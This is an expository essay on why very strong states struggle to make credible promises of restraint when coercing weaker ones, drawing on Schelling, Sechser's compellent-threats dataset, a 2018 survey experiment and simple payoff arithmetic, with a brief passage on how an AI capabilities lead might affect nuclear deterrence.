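# The assurance problem in coercion: why a much stronger state struggles to promise restraint

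## What a coercive threat has to promise

Coercion, in international politics, means threatening harm to make another state do what one wants, rather than simply taking it by force. The state that makes the demand is the coercer, and the state that receives it is the target. Research on coercion has dealt mostly with whether the coercer can carry out its threat and whether the target believes that it will. But the target must also believe that it will be spared if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling observed that the warning "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't".

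A coercive threat also has to carry an assurance, which is a spoken or implied promise that a state that complies will face no punishment and no further demands. A very strong state has little trouble making its threat believable, but it can have a great deal of trouble making its assurance believable, because the strength that lets it punish a refusal would also let it punish a state that had complied, or demand more from it.

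The same point separates coercion from brute force. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling argued that violence coerces only when its victim can anticipate it and avoid it by giving way. In one of his examples, the American wars against the Comanches, hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them change their behavior was coercion, though the dead might look much the same in both cases. He added that the target must prefer complying to being punished, and the coercer must want compliance more than it wants the target to suffer. If the coercer would be just as happy to destroy the target, the two have no bargain to strike, and the target could not sensibly believe any assurance.

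### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that demands the target refrain from something it has not yet done. During the Cold War, the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to keep Soviet troops out. Compellence, Schelling's term, is coercion that demands a change in what the target is already doing or holding. In June 1945, French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French withdrew. Truman's demand was also unusually easy to trust because it had a clear geographic limit, the pressure would end once France complied, and the two countries were allies.

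Most compellent demands lack those advantages. A deterring state shows its restraint by doing nothing, and each day that the target stays on its side of the line and nobody shoots confirms the assurance again. A compelling state cannot offer this daily proof. In Schelling's example, a coercer that says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" must add that it will not then try for a second mile, and it can hardly show this in advance unless it has a long record of keeping its word.

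The content of the demand can also make restraint harder to promise. A demand to go back is less clear than a demand to stop, because the target has to work out how far back is enough. It was clear what the Berlin garrison would resist. But Schelling pointed out that if the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet forces give way, the Soviets could not have told from the move itself where it would end. He thought the same of a hypothetical Western expedition to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which might have grown into a demand for all of Hungary and then for something beyond it. The coercer may not know where it will stop either. Starting a campaign of pressure disturbs the situation and tempts a government to revise its aims partway through, so even an honest statement of limits can be out of date within weeks.

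Compellence also tends to require the coercer to hurt the target until it yields. The coercer must then promise to stop, whereas a deterring state only has to promise not to start. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, notes a difference between military and economic pressure. A government can keep a promise not to bomb by leaving its aircraft on the ground. To keep a promise to lift sanctions, it has to dismantle them, which may take substantial effort, and the target may doubt that the coercer ever meant to do so.

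In practice, governments disagree about whether a threat is deterrent or compellent. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recalls an argument among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. To Washington they were deterrent because they protected Taiwan from attack, but to Beijing they were compellent because they pressed China to accept the division of what it regarded as one country. A government that believes it is only deterring will see little reason to say where its demands stop, though the target may be waiting to hear it. Deterrence and compellence can also conflict. Pauly argues that threatening North Korea to make it give up its nuclear weapons undercuts the promise on which deterrence on the Korean Peninsula depends, that the North is safe so long as it does not attack.

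### The target's two fears

A target considering whether to give in can fear both that the coercer will punish it anyway and that the coercer will demand more because it gave in. A promise that addresses one fear may not address the other. For example, a coercer that lifts its sanctions on the day the target complies relieves the fear of punishment, at least for that day, but gives no assurance about next year's demands.

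A coercer may punish a target even after it complies. Much bargaining theory assumed that assurances against this would be credible automatically, because carrying out a threat is expensive and can get people killed, so a coercer would have little reason to do it after getting what it wanted. Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), gives several reasons why they are not. A coercer often has demands on several subjects and uses the same punishments to enforce all of them. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders concluded that giving way over their nuclear program would bring no relief from sanctions, because foreign governments also wanted an end to apartheid. Several coercers may each have the power to punish, and a deal with one does not bind the others. A concession can also reveal new information that gives the coercer grounds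 for another threat. Schelling had met a domestic version of the problem. A vague warning about his temper was making some impression on one of his children until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", which implied that behaving well would not prevent his anger.

A target may fear further demands because complying can weaken its position. Sechser cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that yielding to a compellent threat, unlike yielding to a deterrent one, invites later predation. Pauly describes two ways this can happen. The concession may leave the target less able to resist next time, or it may give the target a reputation for giving in. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938 under threat of a German attack, it lost its border fortifications along with the land. Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, but German troops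 were in Prague by the following March.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. In the standard version, the concession itself shifts the balance of power, as it did in 1938. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that the problem is wider. On their account, a rational target considers how likely the coercer is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. The target may doubt that restraint even when the thing at stake has no military value, if the coercer is already strong enough to make new demands whenever it likes. A target that expects new demands whether or not it complies gains nothing by giving way, and may as well keep what it has for as long as it can.

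Some coercers have tried to address both worries. In a passage of Herodotus that Schelling quotes, the Persians tell their envoys to the Ionian cities to begin with a promise. If a city abandons its allies, the Persians will not burn its houses or temples and will treat it no more harshly than they did before the trouble started. The envoys are to threaten slavery, confiscation of land and other punishments only if the city refuses. The Ionians may still have had no reason to believe the promise.

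### Neighboring kinds of assurance

The word "assurance" has two other uses in the study of international politics, and Pauly sums up each of the three meanings in a sentence. Reassuring a rival means telling it "I mean you no harm". Guaranteeing an ally means telling it "I will defend you", as the United States tells South Korea. Coercive assurance means telling a target "if you comply, I will not harm you". The state making this promise does intend harm if the target refuses, and needs the target to believe so. A government that only wants to calm a rival can cancel military exercises or take down guard posts, as the two Koreas did under a 2018 agreement, but a coercer that goes very far with such steps will no longer frighten its target.

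An assurance also differs from a bribe. In 2019 the Trump administration offered North Korea relief from some sanctions, along with aid and investment, if it gave up its nuclear weapons. The relief would have ended a punishment, while the aid and investment would have been a reward. A target that doubts the relief may also doubt the reward, but Pauly thinks that offering a reward can still help because it suggests that the coercer would rather make a deal than go to war.

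### Why strong states fail

Sechser (2010) observes in *Goliath's Curse* that states typically aim compellent threats at considerably weaker opponents, and that these threats often fail. By one count that Pauly cites, stronger coercers got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time, whereas the strongest states should succeed most of the time if coercion depended only on threats.

In 1939, Stalin threatened Finland with war unless it gave him a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a border further from Leningrad, as Sechser recounts in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Finland refused. The Soviet Union attacked on November 30, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, and took more territory than it had demanded. Under a deal on the original terms, Finland would have lost less land and both countries fewer lives, if Finland could have relied on the deal to hold.

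Weak assurances are only one of several explanations scholars have offered for failures of this kind. Another, which Cebul and colleagues review, is that a very strong state can carry out its threats so easily that they are weak evidence of its determination. In Sechser's bargaining account, power emboldens coercers to make bigger demands, which are more likely to be refused. *Contra Schelling* (2025) argues more broadly that coercion by dominant states has become much less effective in a world with more independent actors and more closely connected issues.

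More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Finland fits at least two, since Stalin asked for a lot, and some of the land he wanted, on the Karelian Isthmus, was land Finland would have needed to resist his next demand. The assurance argument's distinctive prediction is that a threat can fail even when the target fully believes it and could bear the losses from complying.

Researchers and governments were slow to take that possibility seriously. Sechser searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, but only four with "compellence" or "compellent". Pauly counted an average of thirteen times more threats than coercive assurances in the National Security Strategy documents that American administrations have issued since 1987. Cebul and colleagues trace the neglect to the Cold War. Because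 each superpower could destroy the other, neither had much reason to suspect that the other would punish it after it backed down, and they usually aimed to deter anyway. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States more often tried to compel weaker states, which had no comparable way to make it keep its promises.

Artificial intelligence raises the same question among the great powers. Mutual vulnerability has limited coercion between them, because two nuclear powers can each devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The policy analyst Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States has limited leverage over Russia, despite an economy about fifteen times as large, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation on the matters it cares about most. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that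 by the mid-2030s a country with a lead in AI might be able to build military hardware so quickly and cheaply that a disarming strike on a nuclear rival would become realistic. At the extreme, that country would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that any state could achieve this, and Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, treat it as an open question. These doubts may not reassure a government that is behind in AI. Patell and Guest worry that states that merely expect the United States to gain such an advantage, and to use it against their survival, might choose preventive war, attacking now because they expect to be weaker later.

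## How power strengthens threats and weakens assurances

Power makes a coercer's threats easier to believe but its assurances harder to believe, so whether power helps the coercer depends on which effect is larger. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. No government decides this way, but Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes targets weighing much the same things when they take what he calls the "concession gamble".

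### The target's arithmetic

Let v be the value to the target of whatever the coercer demands, and C the cost of the punishment. A target that refuses keeps v but faces punishment with probability t, so it can expect v − tC. A target that complies gives up v and still faces punishment with some probability a, so it can expect −aC. Complying is the better choice when

(t − a)C > v

What moves the target is therefore the gap between t and a.

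Suppose the target values what it would give up at 20 (v), and punishment would do it 60 in harm (C). A moderately strong coercer would punish refusal with probability 0.6 and compliance with probability 0.1. Complying therefore reduces the target's expected harm by 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than 20, so the target complies. A much stronger coercer would punish refusal with probability 0.9, but little would restrain it after the target complied, so the target puts the probability of punishment despite compliance (a) at 0.6. Complying now reduces expected harm by only 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the target refuses, although it finds this threat more credible than the weaker coercer's. If the stronger coercer could make a pledge that lowered a to 0.4, the reduction would return to 30 and the target would comply.

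Power usually makes punishment more painful as well as more likely. If C rises to 80 while t stays at 0.9 and a at 0.6, the left side is 24, and the target complies without any pledge. So the rule alone does not determine whether more power helps or hurts a coercer.

Besides punishment, the target may fear that giving in will bring new demands. Let s be the increase in the chance of a further demand if the target concedes, and L the target's loss from that demand. The target now complies only if (t − a)C is greater than v + sL. With s at 0.3 and L at 40, conceding adds an expected loss of 12, so (t − a)C must exceed 32. Even the moderately strong coercer now fails, because its (t − a)C is 30.

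| Coercer | t | a | C | (t − a)C | No fear of further demands (20) | Fear of further demands (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately strong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 30 | Complies | Refuses |
| Much stronger | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Much stronger, with a pledge | 0.9 | 0.4 | 60 | 30 | Complies | Refuses |
| Much stronger, harsher punishment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80 | 24 | Complies | Refuses |
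| Much stronger, pledge and harsher punishment | 0.9 | 0.4 | 80 | 40 | Complies | Complies |

A coercer can achieve only so much by making its threat more certain. Since t cannot exceed 1, no threat will work at the original values of v and C once a passes two-thirds. Harsher punishment can achieve more, but it only multiplies the gap between t and a, so it does nothing if there is no gap. Pauly likewise argues, without the algebra, that targets will accept a bigger risk of being punished anyway when the punishment for refusing is worse, but that they always need some assurance. His example is Iran, which cut back its nuclear weapons program in 2003 after the United States invaded Iraq, though nobody had tried to assure it. Iran made only a partial concession, moving to work that it could more easily deny, and its leaders then tentatively sought an assurance.

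### What more power changes

Cebul and colleagues argue that power weakens assurances because a stronger state is more likely to win a war, and so will be readier to threaten one again even after the target has complied. The target can see this and suspects that today's demand is the first of several. Cebul and colleagues do not claim to know whether this effect outweighs the gain in the credibility of the threat. They concede that the point at which extra power starts to do harm is hard to specify in advance, and that it may shift with a coercer's alliances, type of government or membership in international institutions.

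The theory is hard to refute by counting coercive successes and failures because it is compatible with both. Its firmer prediction is that greater power makes threats more believable and assurances less believable, which the three authors tested in a survey experiment.

A coercer's strength also removes the target's means of enforcing a deal. Pauly points out that when two states are equally strong, either can punish the other for breaking a deal. A weak target that has kept its side may have little recourse if a strong coercer breaks its promise.

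Not everyone accepts that power raises t. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that threats that are easy to carry out are weak evidence of determination. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds this odd, because an adversary has little reason to doubt that a country will do something easy. He argues that in Chamberlain's own cases, adversaries doubted American willingness to fight a long ground war, which would still have been a heavy burden. If he is right, t can be high for a week of bombing and low for an occupation, and a target that thinks it can survive the bombing may refuse for reasons unrelated to assurances.

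Power can also raise v by tempting the coercer to ask for more. The strong coercer with the harsher punishment succeeded at 24 because it asked for something worth 20. If it had asked for something worth 25, it would have failed.

### Why a target might choose a losing war

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser starts from the harm a target suffers by getting a reputation for giving in. A coercer that understood this harm could compensate for it by asking for less or adding a side payment, and even a target that cared a great deal about its reputation would then accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes coercers more likely to underestimate the harm and offer too little. On this account, strong states fail because of a kind of ignorance that they could in principle correct.

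His later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, has a related model that makes the reputational loss easy to calculate. A coercer and a target dispute something worth 1, and they may have another dispute later. If the target refuses the coercer's demand, they fight a war for the whole prize. The coercer wins with probability p, and each side suffers losses from the fighting. The target may be "tough", meaning that its losses from fighting would be relatively small, or "weak", and the coercer does not know which.

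Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.6 and that war would reduce a tough target's payoff by 0.1 and a weak target's by 0.3. The tough target can expect 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so it will hand over up to 0.7 to avoid war. The weak target will hand over up to 0.9. If the two states might have another dispute, however, the weak target has a reason to hold out. A coercer that has learned the target is weak will demand 0.9 next time, while one that thinks the target is tough will demand only 0.7. If the later dispute counts for half as much as the present one, because it is some way off and may never happen, the weak target loses an extra 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by giving in now, so it will refuse any demand above 0.8. That 0.1 is the model's version of sL, and a believable promise not to make further demands would reduce it.

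In this model, strong coercers fail more often because they gamble more. The coercer can make a modest demand that any target would accept, or a high one that only a weak target would accept. A strong coercer has a low cost of war and can extract much more from a weak target than from a tough one. If its cost of war is 0.05, under Sechser's formula it should try the high demand whenever it thinks the chance of a tough target is below about 57 percent. A less powerful coercer, with twice the cost of war and half the ability to hurt the target, should try it only when that chance is below 40 percent. If we treat every prior belief about the target's toughness as equally likely, the stronger coercer's opening demand fails about 16 percent of the time and the less powerful one's 8 percent. The stronger coercer is still better off on average. Its failures come from taking a favorable gamble, not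 from the ignorance described in *Goliath's Curse*.

The reputation argument has several critics. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) uses a series of models to show that a state with limited resources and several challengers may need to appease one of them to deter the rest, as imperial Britain did with some success. Pauly asks why a government would protect its reputation for the future if that meant certainly losing what it values today.

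Cebul and colleagues object instead that the reputation motive is unnecessary, because a target that expects further demands no matter what it does already has enough reason to refuse. In the terms of the rule, Sechser's targets refuse because s is high, while those in Cebul and colleagues' account refuse because a has come close to t, if we count the harm from later demands as part of the punishment.

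The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, argues that states give in more readily when they do not expect future challenges, which would be true on either account. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, similarly argues that a government that expects frequent conflict with another is quicker to impose sanctions on it, but that the target expects the conflict too and so concedes less.

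The two explanations have different implications for a coercer. If Sechser is right, it should ask for less or offer more in return. It can also expect less trouble with a target whose toughness it already knows, since that target has nothing to gain by pretending. If Cebul and colleagues are right, the coercer's knowledge of the target matters much less than the target's beliefs about the coercer.

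Pauly objects that side payments leave the target just as suspicious. This seems to me too strong as a general rule, and the arithmetic is more favorable to side payments than the objection implies.

The strong coercer that was stuck at 18 needs to add a payment of only slightly more than 2, provided the target receives it before giving anything up, because a payment due afterwards is one more promise from the same coercer.

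### When a coercer needs to promise anything

Schelling held that every coercive threat needs an assurance. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus reach a narrower conclusion in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their model, threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one. Assurances matter only when there would be a war without them. This can happen when power is shifting between the two sides, or when neither side places enough value on the compromises between total victory and total defeat.

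This disagreement is partly about words. For Schelling and Pauly, any threat that leaves the target a choice contains an assurance, believable or not. Kydd and McManus ask when a state has to do something extra to provide one. Both views fit the moderately strong coercer in the table, which made no pledge because the target already put its chance of punishment after complying at only 0.1.

As Cebul and colleagues describe the model, the extra assurance is believable because the model assumes that leaders suffer politically at home if they break a public assurance. Other researchers doubt that this political damage is large enough to matter. Without it, a very strong state would have few obvious ways to make the assurance believable.

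### Why a coercer might punish anyway

Pauly's reasons why *a* may be well above zero include the entangled demands, rival coercers and awkward revelations described earlier. He begins, however, with coercers that never meant to keep their word. Some have already decided to attack and are negotiating to hide that decision. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Others want to make an example of the target. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the crew's release had been secured, so that other governments would see that the United States set the terms in such situations.

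A coercer may also promise restraint sincerely and then lose control of its allies. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms of surrender with the British garrison of some 2,300 men at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York. His Native allies, who had helped make the French threat formidable, had traveled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only payment, and the terms denied it to them. They attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. Pauly thinks it is common for a government to recruit partners to make its threat more severe and then find that some of them want more from the target than it does, or have their own means of punishing it.

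Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, called the resulting problem the assurance dilemma. What a coercer does to make its threat more believable makes its assurance less believable. He thinks this trade-off can be steady with relative power, as each increase in strength makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so. With other measures, the trade-off can come suddenly, when the coercer gives up control over whether to punish.

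In *The Credibility Paradox* (2013), the political scientist Max Abrahms had attributed a similar trade-off to psychology. People tend to infer what an opponent wants from how it behaves, so they assume that a group using extreme violence has extreme aims. Abrahms was writing about terrorists, whose attacks convince governments that the threat is real but also that concessions would not satisfy the attackers. Terrorist groups are usually much weaker than the states they attack, so if he is right, even a weak coercer can have an assurance problem. It also follows that a strong state could make its own problem worse by its choice of methods. Cebul and colleagues object that his theory is too rigid, because it implies that any escalation that strengthens a threat must also weaken the assurance. They also think that a target without this bias could have good reasons for the same distrust.

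### Improving one without weakening the other

Pauly describes three ways for a coercer to lower a while leaving t largely unchanged. If strengthening an assurance always weakened the threat by the same amount, a coercer could do little except choose how much of one to trade for the other. For example, a coercer that gives up its means of punishment to prove it won't use them can no longer make a credible threat.

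A coercer with several demands can attach a separate punishment to each. If some sanctions are tied only to the target's weapons, for example, the target can get them lifted by giving up the weapons, while a separate threat over its treatment of prisoners stays as strong as before. The coercer can also keep potential spoilers out of the negotiations or buy them off. And it can reveal what it already knows about the target's misdeeds, so the target need not worry that confessing to them will lead to new demands.

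Some of these steps are also evidence of good faith. Separating demands means telling a domestic interest group that its favorite cause will have to wait, and a government that planned to punish the target anyway would have little reason to disappoint that group. Pauly (2025), in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff*, even calls deterrence and reassurance complementary. That is easier to accept for measures like these than for military power, where the two conflict under his own theory.

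These remedies deal mainly with the immediate fear of punishment. Pauly thinks this fear comes first, because a target that expects to suffer as soon as it complies has no reason to care what happens in five years. Once it is reasonably sure of relief, it may accept a deal even though the coercer could go back on it later. But it may also refuse, as in the table, where fear of further demands was enough to turn 30 from a success into a failure.

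To ease that longer-term fear, Cebul and colleagues recommend a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of keeping bargains and leaving compliant states alone. They argue that this can make assurances more believable without weakening threats, and that the strongest states need it most. It differs from a reputation for honesty, since a state can bluff in a crisis and still keep every agreement it signs. Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then committed Germany to a series of treaties. In their view, this calmed Germany's neighbors and delayed an alliance between France and Russia, until his successors undid his work.

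A good record can reassure the target of a very strong state in two ways, though not equally well. First, it can suggest that the coercer's aims are limited. This helps a target that is unsure what the coercer wants, but it does not settle what the coercer will want once it is stronger or has a new leader. Second, the record can serve as collateral if the coercer expects to need it in later disputes and would lose it by cheating now. Cebul and colleagues allow that such collateral might restrain even a state that would otherwise gain by breaking its promise, but only if the state values its reputation more than whatever it could take. A state that expected soon to stop needing other countries' trust would have little to lose by breaking its promise.

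## Evidence from past threats and a survey experiment

The main evidence on how often strong states fail at coercion is the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which Sechser compiled from histories and earlier collections of crises between November 1918 and 2001. He included a case only if one government explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened military force if it refused.

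Sechser left out threats made during a war, threats to rebel groups, and demands that a target accept what the coercer had already taken. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an island both claimed and warning the other to drop its claim. Either could have complied by doing nothing, so he treated these threats as deterrent. He also left out vague or implied demands, since a target might refuse one only because it had misunderstood it.

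That left 210 threats, about two and a half a year. The target complied in full with 87 of them, or 41 percent. The coercer had the larger military budget in 78 percent of cases. These coercers got full compliance 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for coercers with the smaller budget. Nuclear weapons did not seem to help either. Nuclear-armed states threatened states without nuclear weapons 33 times and succeeded six times, or 18 percent, compared with 46 percent for all other threats.

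Sechser warns that these are raw comparisons. Weak and strong coercers make different demands of different targets, and a weak state that threatens a stronger one has probably chosen an issue it cares about much more than its target does. In 1922 Turkey demanded that Britain, France and Italy withdraw their troops from land it was reclaiming from Greece, which mattered far more to Turkey than to them. The nuclear figure is based on six successes. Sechser also notes that the political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, using other data, found that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win their crises.

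One comparison in the dataset fits poorly with the assurance argument. Coercers that mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers after making a threat succeeded half the time, while those that did neither succeeded one time in eight. If displays of force weakened assurances as much as they strengthened threats, coercers that used them should not have succeeded this often. But governments that mobilize probably care more about the dispute to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

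Sechser came closer to testing assurances themselves in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, which examined how easily each coercer could return with another demand. As Cebul and colleagues summarize his results, targets were more likely to resist a coercer that was nearby, had attacked or threatened them before, or could project military power over a distance. A nearby coercer with forces that can reach the target should also make more believable threats, so if targets had worried only about the threat, they should have given in to such coercers more often, not less.

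This is probably the best statistical evidence that targets resist because they fear further demands, but it is indirect, and Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot prove this motive. Neighbors often quarrel over land, which the target may value more than whatever a distant power wants from it. A country that has suffered an attack before may also refuse out of anger.

### The 2018 experiment

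An experiment can keep the demand the same and change only the coercer. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2025 and imagined advising the American president. In the scenario, China's president demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. He says he looks forward to peaceful relations once the dispute is over, but threatens "more active measures" if the United States refuses. American experts explain that China would harass and possibly fight American patrols to push them out of international waters near its coast.

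Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix (Online)*, give the full wording of the survey experiment. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that China had military superiority in the area and would win a fight there, while the rest read the same about the United States. Separately, some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam, while the rest read that China had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

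Respondents then chose one of four replies to China, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They also rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States conceded. The first rating measured belief in the threat, and the second, reverse-scored, measured belief in the assurance.

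The table gives the average change in each answer, in points on its scale. The last two columns cover only the 295 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree, whom Cebul and colleagues analyzed separately as a rough stand-in for policymakers. A dagger marks effects that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Answer | Chinese superiority, everyone | Record of restraint, everyone | Chinese superiority, older graduates | Record of restraint, older graduates |
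|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat | +0.40 | −0.01† | +0.39 | +0.16† |
| Belief in the assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 | −0.27† | +0.49 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.16† | −0.39 |

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable, with little effect on belief in the threat. The researchers estimate that this record made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

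But more power still helped China on balance. Respondents who read that China was stronger were less willing to resist it, because superiority strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the threat could still become much more credible, since the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry it out. They suggest that when a target already believes the threat, more power could add little to it while still weakening the assurance, and so make the target resist more. That follows from the arithmetic of the previous section, where the probability of punishment cannot rise above 1. The experiment did not test it, because even respondents who read that China would win rated the credibility of its threat, on average, only slightly above the middle of the scale.

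Cebul and colleagues also estimated how much of power's effect on resistance came from changes in each belief. Greater Chinese power increased resistance through its effect on beliefs about the assurance, but reduced resistance by a larger amount through its effect on beliefs about the threat. These estimates hold only if no unmeasured factor influenced both what respondents believed and how they wanted to reply, and the researchers could not rule out such a factor.

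Power also weakened the assurance only slightly, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in respondents' answers. When Cebul and colleagues applied the strictest correction for running several tests, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant once they controlled for respondents' age, education and other traits. The effect of restraint was nearly twice as large and was significant with or without those controls. Respondents therefore rated a strong China with a good record as slightly more trustworthy than a weak China with a bad one.

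In the experiment, a good record helped a weaker China about as much as a stronger one. Strong coercers may still need a good record more, as Cebul and colleagues argue, because they start from a worse position.

### How far the experiment reaches

The survey sampled ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether to give in to China. Cebul and colleagues reply that experienced officials tend to think further ahead than the public, so they should worry more about what a coercer will do next. The results for respondents over 40 with a degree loosely fit this argument. Restraint had a larger effect on them, and Chinese superiority no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to resist. But there were fewer than 300 of them, and the researchers concede that the second result is probably due mostly to the small sample. The group is also a poor proxy for senior officials,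 since age and a degree do not imply experience in foreign policy.

The choice of target may be a bigger limitation. Most of the targets in Sechser's dataset were much weaker than the state threatening them. The United States in the scenario could lose a naval clash near China and still be a nuclear power on the other side of the Pacific, and the islands it would be conceding were Japan's. Finland in 1939 had far more to fear from a second demand. Power might therefore weaken assurances more in a very lopsided confrontation than it did in the experiment, though a target in that position would also have more to fear from refusing.

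The question about the assurance also combined the two fears a target can have. Respondents were asked whether China would contest the American presence later, which was both the punishment China had threatened and a plausible next step in a longer campaign, so those who distrusted China could have had either in mind.

The description of China's record has a similar problem. In the version where China lacked a reputation for restraint, it had both gone back on a deal and bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, makes this criticism and tries to isolate the effect of the broken promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. For each country the buildup was the same, but only some respondents read that it departed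 from an earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" for China or to military restraint for Japan.

Learning of the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16 points. Takei had expected this difference, reasoning that people attribute a rival's bad behavior to its character and an ally's to its circumstances. The results were weaker when Takei asked whether respondents supported the change in policy, wanted to work with the government, and trusted that government and its citizens. Only three of these eight effects were statistically significant, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of these measures.

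The experiment concerned general promises of peace, with no demand or threat attached, so it bears on coercion only indirectly. It supports part of the case for treating reputation as collateral, since a state that breaks its word loses something. Takei leaves open whether other states therefore believe its promises beforehand. The result for Japan also suggests that allies may forgive a good deal, so a coercer that cares mostly about its standing with allies might lose little by breaking its word to an enemy.

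### Other reasons threats fail

Chamberlain's theory is that a threat shows little resolve when using force would be only a light burden on the state making it. This implies that American threats should have worked better when force was a heavier burden on the United States. She argues that the volunteer army, contractors, drones and deficit spending have lightened that burden since late in the Cold War, and reports that 55 percent of American compellent threats succeeded during the Cold War but only 25 percent afterward. Sechser objects that these figures come from 19 cases, and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. For instance, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972 produced an agreement almost identical to one that Hanoi had accepted three months earlier. If those three count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, about the same as the later rate.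 Chamberlain's broader point, that a threat is more convincing when making it requires some sacrifice, has better support, since it would help explain why mobilizing troops is associated with success in Sechser's own data.

In *On Death Ground*, Haun (2010) argues that strong states fail to coerce weak ones because they demand things that a weak state cannot safely concede. A great power that would easily win a war can demand a great deal, and conceding it might destroy the target state or bring down its government or leader. Such a target will resist if it has any means to. It might refuse even if it fully trusted the coercer to make no further demands.

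Haun tested two rules for predicting failure on 77 crises between 1918 and 2002 in which a great power tried to compel a weaker state. The survival rule predicted failure if the demand threatened the target's survival and the target could resist. The commitment rule, meant to capture the commitment problem, predicted failure if the great power had already deployed enough forces to back up further demands. The survival rule was right 66 percent of the time, and the commitment rule was right in 43 percent of the 67 cases to which it applied. In Haun's statistical models, the deployed forces were associated with success rather than failure.

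This is weaker evidence against the assurance argument than it looks, because deployed forces are a poor measure of the assurance problem. They also make the original threat more believable, so the same troops should push the target both toward conceding and toward resisting. If they help the coercer on balance, that agrees with the 2018 experiment's finding about power in general. The survival rule's score is also less impressive than it sounds, since always predicting success would have been right in 56 percent of the 77 cases. Haun acknowledges that the rule's score drops to 55 percent without the exception for nine targets that had no means of resisting.

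Fear for survival and fear of further demands also overlap. They did for Finland in 1939, where both of Haun's rules correctly predicted that Soviet coercion would fail. The two explanations differ when a leader mainly fears enemies at home, because a promise from the coercer can't help much if conceding would bring on a coup. Haun found no consistent statistical sign of this, though the information on domestic opposition was patchy.

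### Have great powers solved the problem already?

Haun thinks great powers have largely overcome their commitment problems by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, exchanging concessions in small steps, and making it easier for the target's leader to give way without humiliation. In 1999, for example, the United States agreed that Russian troops could join the peacekeeping force in Kosovo under a United Nations mandate, while still insisting that Serbia give up control of the province.

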